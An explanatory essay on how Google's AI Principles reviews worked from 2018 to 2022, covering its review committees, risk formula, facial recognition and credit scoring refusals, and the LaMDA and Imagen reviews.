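# Google's AI Principles reviews and the restructuring of its responsible innovation team

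## How an AI Principles review worked, 2018 to 2022

In June 2018, Google published its AI Principles, a set of rules for developing and using artificial intelligence. At the same time, it founded a central group, the Responsible Innovation team, to assess products, research projects and commercial deals against those rules. Google called these assessments AI Principles reviews. Difficult cases went to a committee of senior executives, known by 2021 as the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC). The system stayed largely the same through the end of 2022. Google broke up the team in 2024 and rewrote the principles in February 2025.

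Most public knowledge of the reviews comes from Google's own four yearly progress updates, a series of blog posts and a one-page summary of the procedure. Google chose which cases to describe in them. Reporters have added accounts from employees, many of them unnamed. Neither kind of evidence is neutral, so it matters which one a claim rests on.

### Project Maven and the rules of 2018

Google published the principles during a staff revolt over a military contract. The contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative that used AI to analyze drone footage as part of the military's targeting work (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In April 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to withdraw the company from the project. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino 2018) reports that a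 dozen employees resigned afterwards. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018), citing several people who knew of the announcement, reported that Google would keep working on Maven through March 2019 and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

Pichai published the principles within days. Press accounts usually treat them as Google's answer to the protest, but Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the company's first work on an "ethical charter" to 2017. Both accounts can be true. An existing draft would explain how Google published a seven-part charter so soon after Greene's announcement, and the protest may explain why weapons feature so prominently in it.

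The charter has two halves. In the first, Google set seven objectives for its AI applications. They should:

1. benefit society;
2. neither introduce unfair bias nor make existing bias worse;
3. undergo design and testing that guard against unintended harm;
4. remain open to human direction, feedback and appeal;
5. protect privacy by design;
6. meet rigorous scientific standards;
7. go only to uses consistent with the rest of the charter.

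The seventh objective lists four factors for judging a likely use: how close the technology is to a harmful application, whether it is unique or generally available, how large its impact will be, and whether Google is supplying a general tool or building a custom one for a client.

The other half is a list of four kinds of technology that Google undertook not to design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with the rider that where the risk of harm is material Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
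- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly to facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies that collect or use information in ways that break international norms;
- technologies whose very purpose conflicts with established principles of human rights and international law.

These four prohibitions, which Google dropped in the 2025 rewrite, are less absolute than readers have tended to remember. The ban on overall harm includes a cost-benefit test, so it works much like an eighth objective. The ban on weapons depends on a technology's principal purpose, which leaves room for a general-purpose tool that an army happens to use. It is arguable whether Project Maven would have failed this test, since software that sorts drone footage is not a weapon, though one could fairly argue that it directly facilitates injury. Pichai also wrote that Google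 would keep working with governments and the military in cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research, product development and business decisions. Six months later, in a December 2018 blog post, Google said they were "intentionally high-level" so that they could stay flexible as technology changed. The later description fits the text better. No objective comes with a measure or a limit, and two of them can conflict, so how they apply depends a good deal on who interprets them. Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) gives an example of such a conflict. A team that collects less personal data protects privacy, but it may then lack the data to find out whether its product treats some groups unfairly.

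### Who did the reviewing

Google said in 2021 that the Responsible Innovation team began with "half a dozen" full-time employees, drawn from the company's existing specialists. The team also had part-time members. In December 2018 Google announced a formal review structure with three groups. The Responsible Innovation team did the daily work and the initial assessments. Its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers, and lawyers. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, contributed knowledge of particular technologies and fields. A council of senior executives handled the hardest questions, including any decision that affected several products.

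By then reviewers had completed more than 100 reviews, or about four a week since June. Google reported that most of the projects already met the principles. Reviewers required changes to some work. For example, researchers in visual speech recognition, which infers words from lip movements, had to describe its benefits as an assistive tool and the limits of the model. Google held back a few products, including a general-purpose facial recognition service.

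Google's 2021 update shows the structure in a diagram of three tiers, which do not match the three groups of 2018.

The product teams are the bottom tier, with their own experts in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (the staff who write and enforce rules against abuse of a product). The middle tier includes the Responsible Innovation team and committees for cloud computing, hardware, and health, where Google set up a Health Ethics Committee in 2020. The ATRC is at the top. The Responsible Innovation team had handled the first assessment of every case under review in 2018, but by 2021 it was one reviewer among several, and people inside the product teams were responsible for the first assessment. The group of senior experts no longer had its own tier.

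Some of the specialized committees had firmer rules than the central team. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, had two committees. One reviewed products in development. It assessed the possible benefits and harms under each principle, held a live discussion, and produced a plan for bringing the product into line with the principles. The other reviewed custom projects for individual customers at an early stage. Google wrote that its four members, all senior executives, had to agree on any decision, or the case could be escalated. Any one of them could therefore hold up a deal. Google has not described a similar rule for the central team.

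Google described the ATRC as a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives. It handled cases that other reviewers escalated and those most likely to set a precedent, and it could make policy for several product areas at once. According to Google's 2020 update, a senior council of executives could significantly change or stop a project that came before it. These executives also ran the businesses under review, and by Google's description nobody from outside the company had a seat.

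Google tried once to add outsiders. It had promised an external advisory group in the December 2018 post, and on March 26, 2019 Kent Walker, then its senior vice president for global affairs and chief legal officer, announced one at an MIT Technology Review (2019) conference. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) planned four meetings that year and a published summary of the discussions. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders then signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, whom the organizers accused of hostility to transgender people (Common Dreams, 2019). Google ended the council on April 4, before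 it had met. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) wrote that the members had expected to spend the whole first day "stress testing" a draft policy on face recognition. Google continued to consult outside experts but chose them case by case.

### Text-to-speech through the four steps

Google's undated one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, divides a review into intake, analysis, decision and adjustment. Google cautioned in it that every review is unique and that the summary is only a high-level overview. Text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in a synthetic voice, is a good test of the summary because reviewers considered it more than once. They first reviewed a research paper, which Google described in 2019, and then a series of product proposals, which it described in 2020.

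**Intake.** Any team could ask for advice. Reviewers also looked through a pipeline of new papers, product ideas and other projects, and for each case they identified the principles that applied. The speech paper came from a Google research group. Speech systems often needed retraining on large amounts of data for each new task, but the group's network needed such training only once and could then adapt to a new speaker with much less data and time. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) listed the concerns that the paper might lead to overall harm and that it might be unfair to some communities if the model reproduced voices of certain ages, accents or genders more easily than others. Google did not say whether the researchers had asked for the review or the reviewers had found the paper.

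**Analysis.** At this stage reviewers estimated the scale and scope of the benefits and harms, consulting the company's privacy, security and fairness specialists where needed. The technology could provide a synthetic voice for people with voice disabilities, the nerve disease ALS, or a tracheotomy. It could also be used to deceive people by imitating a particular person, or to attack security systems that recognize their owner's voice. Two technical findings decided the outcome. The network needed better training recordings than arbitrary clips from the internet could provide, and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker.

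Reviewers also applied precedents at this stage, drawing on a library of past cases kept by the central team. Google compared this practice to case law. By 2022, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, reviewers could draw lessons from thousands of earlier reviews. The comparison with case law is limited because a court publishes its judgments and lets the losing side argue from them, while Google published a handful of summaries.

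The reviewers concluded that the paper was broadly in line with the principles and that the group could publish it. At the same time, Google decided not to release the models or code that could build a voice from arbitrary recordings. The case became the precedent. When product teams later proposed to use text-to-speech, reviewers escalated several of the cases to the executive council, because the one-page procedure reserved any decision that might affect multiple products for senior executives.

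Google explained the council's reasoning in a July 2020 blog post. The executives weighed the risks of voice mimicry, manipulated media and defamation against a better interface for many products and improved accessibility. The post lists people with hearing impairments as the beneficiaries, though people who had lost their voices, as in the 2019 case, would make more sense for a technology that produces sound. Product teams could use the technology if users consented and privacy and security protections ran on the device. The refusal to open-source the models remained in place and became company-wide policy.

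The precedent held, although the facts behind the first decision could become outdated. Advances in technology could change whether clips from the internet were enough to copy a voice and whether a listener could hear the difference. Precedents based on such facts need constant revision, and Google wrote in 2020 that its staff revisited precedents regularly as new solutions emerged.

**Adjustment.** Reviewers could recommend technical tests, such as a check for unfair bias, or call in an outside human rights expert, and they proposed ways to reduce the risks. The product team then made the changes, which for text-to-speech were the consent requirement and the protections on the device.

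The sources differ on the order of the last two steps. In the one-page version, adjustment comes after the decision, but in the diagram of the 2020 update, the product team adjusts its approach before the central team or the executives decide. The order matters because deciding last lets someone with authority see the altered product before it goes out, while deciding first means relying on the team's promise to make the changes and checking later that it did. Google wrote in 2020 that leadership signed off on agreed mitigations, which then became part of the product's development plan, but it did not describe a check after that.

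Google's lists of possible outcomes also differ. The *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes "launch guidance" that may be approval, approval with recommendations, or a "more holistic rework". A Google blog post from the same year lists approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. Unlike non-approval, a rework lets the team try again, and conditions are binding while recommendations are not. Google wrote that it approved the majority of projects for launch if the teams applied the reviewers' suggestions. In the text-to-speech case, reviewers conditionally approved use in products but rejected open release.

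### The risk formula of 2022

Through 2021, Google said its reviewers weighed benefits against harms but did not explain how they measured either. In 2022, the central team adopted an updated risk assessment framework, meant to identify and measure ethical risks throughout a product's life and match each risk with a way to reduce it. The framework came with a classification of harms that social scientists, engineers and ethics staff had compiled from published research and hundreds of Google's past analyses.

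At the center is a formula. Risk, in Google's definition, is a function of the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. The simplest way to write this is

$$R = M \times L \times F$$

where *M* stands for how bad the harm is when it happens, *L* for how likely it is, and *F* for how often the occasion for it arises. Google also defined inherent risk, which is the amount of risk that exists before anyone applies controls such as filters or consent screens. Reviewers used it to decide which risks deserved attention first.

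Google gave no scale for the three factors, so any illustration has to supply one. Suppose that reviewers score each factor from 1 to 5 for an imaginary voice assistant. **All the scores below are invented.**

| Imagined harm | Magnitude | Likelihood | Frequency | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mispronounces names from some languages | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| A fraudster uses it to imitate a victim's relative | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
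| It reads a private message aloud in company | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

The formula ranks the three harms, so reviewers with limited time know where to begin. It doesn't determine whether Google should release the assistant, because it sets no limit on acceptable scores. If Google refused anything with a score above 50, it would release the assistant unchanged. A limit of 35 would block the assistant over mispronounced names but not over fraud, and a limit of 20 would block it over both. Google listed "clearer standards of acceptable risk" among the things that the framework should help to develop, so such standards were still an aim in 2022.

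Even the order depends on the scale. Many people would say that a fraud is much more than two and a half times as bad as a mispronounced name. If the five grades of magnitude counted as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the fraud would score 96 and rank above the mispronounced names, which would stay at 40. Choosing the scale is an ethical judgment made before the scores are calculated.

Controls reduce the risk score by lowering one of its factors. If a consent check cut the likelihood of fraud from 3 to 1, the score would fall from 30 to 10. The inherent risk would still be 30, which is the relevant figure for anyone who doubts that the check will work.

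Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google gave the example of a tool that helps specialists diagnose disease, which may raise worries about fairness and privacy, but patients lose something if nobody releases it. To continue with the invented numbers, suppose the harm to people who have lost their voices and must do without a synthetic one scores 4 for magnitude, 5 for likelihood and 2 for frequency, which multiply to 40. That favors release when compared with the fraud alone, at 30, but holding back when compared with all three harms together, at 82. Google's description includes no rule for choosing between these comparisons. The closest is the old condition on overall harm, that benefits must "substantially" outweigh risks, but a reader could take that word to mean 1.5 times as much or ten times as much.

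A review can reasonably count the harm of delay, because one that considers only what might go wrong will find something wrong with every medicine. But a product team can always argue that delay would do harm, and it will usually know more than the reviewers about the good its product might do. In practice, a refusal under the framework therefore depended on somebody's judgment and on whether that person could enforce it.

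In 2022 Google piloted something closer to a legal test for one of its four bans, a framework for reviewing projects that might involve surveillance. Reviewers asked about the end use, then whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and then considered safeguards such as contract terms that require faces to be blurred. With help from the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility, Google settled on four minimum norms from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. The company used the framework to review Dynamic World, a dataset that maps land cover from satellite images in near real time, which was a fairly easy case because its purpose was environmental research.

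### Whether a team had to ask

The review process affected only projects that entered it, and Google described entry in similar terms for years. In its 2021 update, Google wrote that all employees "are encouraged to engage" with the process throughout a project. In a blog post the same year, it wrote that any employee, at any level, "is encouraged to apply". In its 2022 post, it wrote that a team "can request" a review before launch.

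On the same page where it described the tiers, Google wrote in 2021 that its Privacy Advisory Council "reviews all projects for potential privacy concerns", whether or not they involve AI. Google could evidently run a review that covered every project, but it did not claim to do so for the AI Principles. It was willing to impose requirements in related areas, and made a training course on the principles mandatory for cloud staff who dealt with customers.

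A project could be reviewed even if its team didn't request it. According to Google's 2020 account, reviewers checked the pipeline of research and customer deals and picked out projects of heightened risk "that should require a formal review". A Google representative told Synced (2020) that anything the company felt might conflict with the principles would go through one. In 2021 the ATRC also decided that no large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) should launch without a full AI Principles review. That is the clearest requirement in any of the four updates, and the council would probably not have needed it if review had already been compulsory for everything.

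In 2020 Google added a "sensitive topics" review for research papers, separate from the AI Principles review. It told researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), based on internal communications and interviews with researchers, found at least three cases in which the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The involvement of public relations staff suggests that this review had a different purpose from the AI Principles review, which was to protect the company's reputation.

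AI Principles reviews were probably voluntary by default, except for language models and projects that the reviewers identified and chose to review. Google Cloud's committees seem to have worked more systematically, though Google did not write that every cloud project passed through them. A Bloomberg investigation also found that AI ethics reviews at Google were "almost entirely voluntary" by 2023. It drew on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents, and was reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

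Reviews were voluntary, but Google counted hundreds in 2022 alone, and teams from Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant requested them. The company never published the number of AI projects that went ahead without a review, so its count doesn't establish what share of its work was reviewed. The teams most willing to request a review may also have been those whose projects were least likely to raise concerns.

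### Gates, vetoes and the five questions

People who argue about corporate review often confuse different powers. A *launch gate* is a check a product must pass before release. A *veto* is the power to stop a launch unless someone more senior overrules the decision. An *advisory review* produces findings that the product team may decline to follow. *Escalation* means passing a disputed or difficult case to a more senior body.

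A company can require every product to undergo an advisory review, or it can make review voluntary but let reviewers veto whatever teams submit. Going by the company's stronger descriptions, Google's arrangements between 2018 and 2022 looked more like the second. The 2019 update gives the senior experts "authority to make product or technology launch decisions", and in the one-page summary the reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. The phrase "launch guidance", from 2022, is weaker and could equally describe an advisory review.

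There is good evidence that someone at Google could refuse proposals, and did. Claims Journal's *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021), a reprint of a Reuters report that relied on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at three companies, recorded that Google had blocked new features for analyzing emotions since early 2020. In 2021 Google's reviewers decided against publicly releasing models that generate photorealistic faces. A year earlier they had allowed a paper on how to fool deepfake detectors but withheld the accompanying model. Several of these published refusals, like the one on text-to-speech, concerned giving models away to the public. A company gives up much less by refusing to do that than by stopping a product that a division depends on, so reviewers who could block these releases may not have been able to stop such a product.

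The same five questions therefore apply to each of the eight cases between 2018 and 2026:

1. **Was review required?** An encouragement to apply does not count as a requirement, and neither does a habit of applying.
2. **Could reviewers stop the launch?** The best evidence is a launch that they did stop, against the wishes of the team that wanted it.
3. **Who could overrule them?** Under the system of 2021 the answer on paper was the ATRC. An executive who simply went ahead would be a different answer.
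4. **Whom did the reviewers report to?** Reviewers whose own managers answer for a product's success have less freedom than reviewers in a separate department. The Responsible Innovation team changed departments more than once, beginning with its move into Google's compliance office in 2022.
5. **What did Google publish?** Up to 2022 it published selected cases and growth rates. It reported, for instance, that reviews leading to a model card or data card (a public document on how a model or dataset was made and tested) had risen by 68 percent in a year, without giving the number they had risen from.

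## Facial recognition and credit scoring, 2018 to 2021

Google's two best documented refusals both came from Google Cloud. In 2018 it declined to offer a general-purpose facial recognition service, and in 2019 and 2020 it repeatedly declined to build systems that assess whether someone should get a loan. In both cases the first reviewers worked in the business whose products they assessed.

### Cloud's two committees

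Google Cloud began work on its own review process almost as soon as Google published the AI Principles. According to *Shannon Vallor*, a Google Research profile of the philosopher of technology, Vallor started advising Cloud on the process in July 2018. That December she also joined the central Responsible Innovation team, which was then part of global affairs, the division responsible for public policy and government relations.

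This work produced two committees, which staff called Iced Tea, for products, and Lemonaid, for custom deals. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, reported that nobody at Cloud could explain the names. Iced Tea considered, for example, software to check whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. A manager could also use it against union organizers, and a government could adapt it to track dissidents. As an example of Lemonaid's work, Andrew Moore, the head of Cloud's AI business, told Kahn that Google had turned down a customer who wanted to measure callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, because the software might discriminate by race or ethnicity.

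Tracy Frey, a Cloud director who sat on both committees, described their work in a company blog post, *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (2020). She wrote that Cloud reviewed new AI products and similar ones already on sale, and that it reviewed custom deals "well before they are signed". This is closer to a requirement than Google's language about the central reviews, which it only encouraged teams to request. But Frey also wrote that Cloud had changed its view of which deals were in scope over time, and she did not describe what happened to a team that skipped the review.

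The two committees' work overlapped. If Iced Tea declined to develop a product, a customer could still ask Cloud to build a custom version, and Lemonaid then faced much the same question, as happened with credit scoring.

### The facial recognition decision

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software use another's. With a general-purpose facial recognition API, a customer such as a film archive or a police force could search images for any face it chose, and Google would have little control over that choice.

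By Google's account, Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer such an API, and in 2018 the ATRC, the council of senior executives, affirmed the proposal. The executives advised the team to build more narrowly focused products instead. Google has not described anyone in Cloud who wanted to launch the service and was overruled, which weakens the case as evidence of a veto.

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced in December 2018 that "unlike some other companies" Google Cloud would not offer general-purpose facial recognition APIs before working through "important technology and policy questions", as quoted by the security news site SC Media. Amazon was the obvious comparison, since it had just told the New York City Council that it supplied its Rekognition service to a variety of government agencies, according to the American civil liberties group the ACLU (2018). The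 ACLU, which had been campaigning alongside a coalition of 70 organizations against government use of the technology, called Google's announcement "a strong first step" and a victory for the company's employees.

The ACLU took the announcement as a commitment not to sell a surveillance product until the dangers had been addressed, but Google's wording was looser. Walker did not list the open questions or say who would decide when Google had answered them.

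Google also continued to use facial recognition in its own products. In Google's *Our approach to facial recognition*, the company distinguishes four technologies:

- detection, which finds a face in a picture;
- clustering, which groups similar faces without naming them;
- authentication, which confirms that a person is who they claim to be;
- identification, which picks a person out of a database.

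Facial identification carries the greatest risk of surveillance, and Google sold devices that perform it to households. *Nest Hub Max*, a Google case study of a smart display, describes an optional feature that recognizes members of a household and keeps their encrypted face models on the device. Google's *Response to Request for Information* (2022), a filing to the White House science office, also describes a security camera that can learn the faces of people its owner knows. The owner opts in, but visitors may have had no say. Google's 2018 refusal applied to supplying other organizations with an open-ended facial recognition tool.

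### Celebrity Recognition and its human rights assessment

Cloud's narrower product, Celebrity Recognition, let media companies search their footage for well-known actors and athletes. The ATRC approved it before Cloud released it. *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers* (Barnes and Schwartz, 2019) announced the launch on October 30, 2019.

Google had commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) while the service was still in development. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), an executive summary, identifies several risks. The industry had no agreed definition of a celebrity, so a database might include children or people who had never consented. Celebrities face harassment on a larger scale than most people, and labeled images could make it easier to produce misleading or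 hateful material about them. News and closed-circuit footage posed greater risks than mainstream film. Governments might also ask media companies to remove footage of politically active celebrities or to hand over data about where those celebrities had been.

The summary pairs most of BSR's recommendations with Google's responses:

| BSR's recommendation | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Limit by contract the content that customers may search | Only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use |
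| Define "celebrity" narrowly, as someone who has deliberately sought a public role | Only people whose main profession involves voluntary media attention |
| Let celebrities opt out | A process for requesting removal from the database |
| Decide which customers may buy the service | Only approved entertainment, media and sports customers with a permitted use |
| Hold regular discussions with customers to discover misuse | No response given |
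| Offer customers guidance and training | No response given |

*Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019), BSR's own post about the project, confirmed that Google had adopted the first four before launch. Those four mostly control who gets into the database and who can use it. The last two concern what customers do afterwards, and BSR warned that Google had limited insight into that.

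At launch Google defined celebrities even more narrowly, as actors and athletes who made their living by appearing on screen. This excluded politicians, whom a government might particularly want to find. The opt-out gave weaker protection, because celebrities could use it only if they knew the database existed.

Customers also could not add anyone to the list, even for private use. This restriction did more than any of the others to keep the service narrow. Barnes and Schwartz explained that it stopped the feature from behaving "more generally". It is not among BSR's recommendations, so it probably came from Google's own designers or reviewers.

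Google paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not review data on the service's performance, which Google examined separately. BSR could therefore warn that such a product might recognize people of some races less accurately than others, but not report whether this one did.

It is also not entirely clear what the assessment influenced. In its 2022 filing, Google wrote that it had commissioned BSR in 2018 to assess facial recognition technologies, and that it "ultimately determined" not to offer a general-purpose API. This suggests that BSR's work informed the refusal. But BSR described the project as a study of facial recognition in the media industry, meant to guide the celebrity service, and dated its summary October 2019. The ATRC may have received early advice from BSR in 2018, but it could not have had the finished assessment by then.

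Google Cloud later withdrew Celebrity Recognition. It marked the feature for retirement in September 2024 and scheduled the shutdown for September 16, 2025. It gave no reason in the notice.

### The credit scoring decisions

A credit scoring model learns from records of past loans. If lenders used to turn down applicants from certain groups more often, the model can learn to do the same. Removing race and gender from the data may not help, because other details, such as an address, can stand in for them. Lawyers call the result disparate impact, when a rule applied equally to everyone does more harm to one group.

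Google said its concern about credit scoring began in 2017. In 2019, Cloud's product committee considered developing a product to assess creditworthiness. It concluded that a system built with the technology and data of the time could have a disparate impact and so conflict with the principle on unfair bias. The committee reconsidered the question in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

Customers kept asking for custom systems anyway. The fullest account is Dave and Dastin (2021), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal. In September 2020 a financial services company proposed that Cloud use AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Cloud expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold. After weeks of discussion, Lemonaid voted unanimously in October to reject the project. It had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous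 year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender.

The committee then adopted a broader policy of declining all financial services deals related to creditworthiness until its concerns were resolved. The sales team learned from the policy that Cloud hoped to build credit applications someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. In its update for 2021, Google described this as a pause across Cloud and wrote that it "remains in place today".

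The two accounts broadly agree, but they are not independent, because Dave and Dastin got much of theirs from Frey. Their report does add details that Google left out of its update, such as the expected size of the market and the number of earlier refusals.

The accounts also differ on how consistently Cloud refused credit proposals. Google wrote that its deal committee decided against "many" of those it saw in 2020, so it may have accepted some. Dave and Dastin mention only refusals. Google described the pause as applying to custom systems and did not mention banks that used Cloud's standard machine-learning tools to train their own credit models.

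### Four votes or twenty

The accounts disagree most clearly about who made these decisions. Google described four senior executives who all had to agree, while Dave and Dastin described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Frey's September 2020 post fits Dave and Dastin's version better, since she wrote that members ranged from people early in their careers to senior executives.

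A large group probably discussed each deal and four executives made the formal decision, though the committee may instead have changed between 2020 and 2021. Kahn still found engineers, managers and social scientists on both committees in January 2022, and Google acknowledged that other staff helped inform the four members' discussions. Unanimity would also be hard to reach with 20 voters. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of supporting a deal, all 20 would support it only about 12 percent of the time.

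Even with four members the rule has a large effect. Suppose that each member independently favors a deal with probability *p*. The chance that all four approve it is $p^4$, the chance that all four reject it is $(1-p)^4$, and in every other case the committee is divided. **The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.**

| Chance that each member favors the deal | All four approve | All four reject | Committee divided | At least three approve |
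|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | less than 1% | 34% | 95% |
| 80% | 41% | less than 1% | 59% | 82% |
| 50% | 6% | 6% | 88% | 31% |

The last column shows how often the deal would pass if three votes were enough. A deal that each member is 80 percent likely to support would pass twice as often under that rule as under unanimity. Real committee members hear the same arguments and influence one another, so they would split less often than the table suggests. Still, if the vote must be unanimous, one determined skeptic can stop a deal that three colleagues want.

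Google wrote that *all* decisions required full agreement. If it meant this literally, the committee also needed all four members to agree before it could reject a deal, so one executive who wanted the business could block a refusal. A divided committee would then have made no decision, and someone more senior might have to settle the matter.

Delay helped a member who was skeptical of a deal, because Cloud reviewed deals before signing them and a customer tired of waiting could go elsewhere. The outcome of escalation was harder to predict. Google wrote that the committee escalated decisions "as needed" but did not name the body that received them, although its diagram of the review system puts the ATRC at the top. Each member thus had a veto that more senior executives could probably overrule. The credit vote in October 2020 was unanimous, so it did not test how the committee handled disagreement.

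### Why Google could refuse

Google acknowledged "potential business opportunities" in facial recognition, and Cloud had high hopes for credit scoring. The potential revenue was considerable, but Cloud did not yet have it. No existing product depended on either service, and no customer would lose something it already used.

Dave and Dastin reported that Cloud's review committee, Iced Tea, had blocked 13 new emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, from a tool that sorted photographs of people by expression. The tool had recognized joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. Iced Tea began reviewing those four in 2021 and was considering dropping them, but had not done so when the report appeared that September. The committee found it easier to block new features than to remove existing ones, although the objection that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different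 feelings applied to both.

Google decided to hold back on facial recognition even though Amazon was already selling a comparable service, and Walker used the contrast to Google's advantage. Civil liberties groups, members of Congress and Google's own employees were all worried about the technology, so holding back could improve the company's reputation. BSR pointed out that such restraint had a limit, since customers Google turned away might buy from a provider with fewer controls.

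The refusals were probably also easier to agree to because neither was permanent. Cloud's sales staff had to accept only that the technology was not ready, not that credit scoring was wrong in principle. But this left Google free to reverse its decisions without meeting any published test.

The reviewers' position inside Cloud is harder to judge. They knew the sales staff and could see deals early, when they were easier to reject. After the repeated refusals, Frey and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling on credit, perhaps to avoid debating the same proposal again. But Cloud's managers were responsible for its revenue, and reviewers who worked under them would have found it harder to oppose a deal that the division badly wanted. Neither case shows what would have happened with such a deal.

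Google announced the facial recognition decision the same year it made it, and the ACLU praised it. The credit refusals became public only in September 2021, about two years after the first one, when Dave and Dastin reported them. Frey had defended this kind of discretion in 2020. She wrote that publishing every decision would breach Cloud's privacy commitments, and that people could trust the process if they understood how Cloud made its decisions.

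## LaMDA and Imagen before Bard

The Google Cloud cases concerned services that Google declined to sell. By 2022, Google's researchers had also built a chatbot and two image generators and described them in detail, but the company would not let the general public use them.

### What Google had built

LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) was a family of language models for open-ended conversation. The largest had 137 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages. According to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the model generated several possible responses, filtered out unsafe ones, checked factual claims with outside tools such as a search system or a calculator, and ranked the remaining responses by quality.

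The researchers based their definition of "unsafe" on the AI Principles, in particular the aims of avoiding harm and unfair bias. They wrote more specific objectives, asked crowdworkers to label whether responses met them, and trained the filter on the labels.

Making the model larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. Training on the labels improved safety more, though LaMDA remained well below the crowdworkers' standard. Only 73.2 percent of its responses that made claims about the outside world were attributable to a known source. In one demonstration, LaMDA answered questions as Mount Everest, and about 30 percent of its responses contained facts that the evaluators could not trace to a source.

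Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that most of their testers found common faults but missed rare ones, which could do more damage. Their safety score also combined every objective into one number and did not record how serious a failure was. In its 2022 risk framework, Google asked reviewers to consider severity, so a good safety score was not enough to decide a review. The researchers described their work as a recipe that Google might eventually follow to make finished versions for particular uses.

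Imagen and Parti produced pictures from written descriptions. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) presented Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. It was a diffusion model, which started with random noise, removed it step by step until a picture emerged, then enlarged the picture twice. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) presented Parti, which built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word.

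The pictures were realistic enough to make deepfakes a serious concern. In a test by Parti's researchers, people shown one of its pictures beside a real photograph found Parti's more realistic about 45 percent of the time. Saharia and colleagues reported that people preferred Imagen's pictures to those of OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which already had a public version.

### A launch gate for language models

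The executives on the ATRC considered large language models in 2021 and decided that research could "continue cautiously" but that no such model should launch without a full AI Principles review. Google reported the decision in a single sentence and gave no reasons.

Under the rule, a team could not launch a language model without going to the reviewers, though teams could still choose whether to request a review for most other products.

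The council's wording requires a review but does not explicitly require the model to pass it, though the executives may have taken that for granted. Even if passing was not required, the rule had some effect, because a team could no longer avoid an unwelcome answer by not requesting a review.

Google also left the scope of the rule open by not defining "large". This could matter for Imagen, because the part that interprets the user's description is a language model with 4.6 billion parameters. One could argue that the rule therefore covered Imagen, or that it covered only models that produce text. Reviewers examined Imagen in any case, so nobody had to settle the question in public.

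The rule also applied late in a model's development, after researchers could already have trained the model, tested it inside the company and published a paper. Google ran 1,024 specialized chips for almost 58 days to give the largest LaMDA model its initial training. Rejecting a model after such an investment would be more expensive than rejecting it at the proposal stage, when Cloud's committees reviewed custom deals.

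The ATRC had made the rule that bound product teams and could presumably waive it. Google's description included nothing that would have prevented the executives from making an exception.

### Eleven reviews and AI Test Kitchen

According to Google, LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. The company said it was taking a careful approach because of concerns about fairness, factual accuracy and anthropomorphization, the tendency to see human traits in things that are not human. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned in January 2022 that people might anthropomorphize LaMDA.

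Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed publicly that LaMDA had become sentient, and Google fired him on July 22, as Cabral (2022) reported in *Google fires software engineer Blake Lemoine who claimed AI chatbot has become*. The company called his claims "wholly unfounded". It also said in its statement on the dismissal, quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, that LaMDA had been through eleven reviews.

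Google gave the same count of eleven LaMDA reviews in July and at the end of the year. Either LaMDA had no further reviews in those five months or the company repeated an old figure. Google also did not explain whether the count included two reviews that the ATRC completed in 2022.

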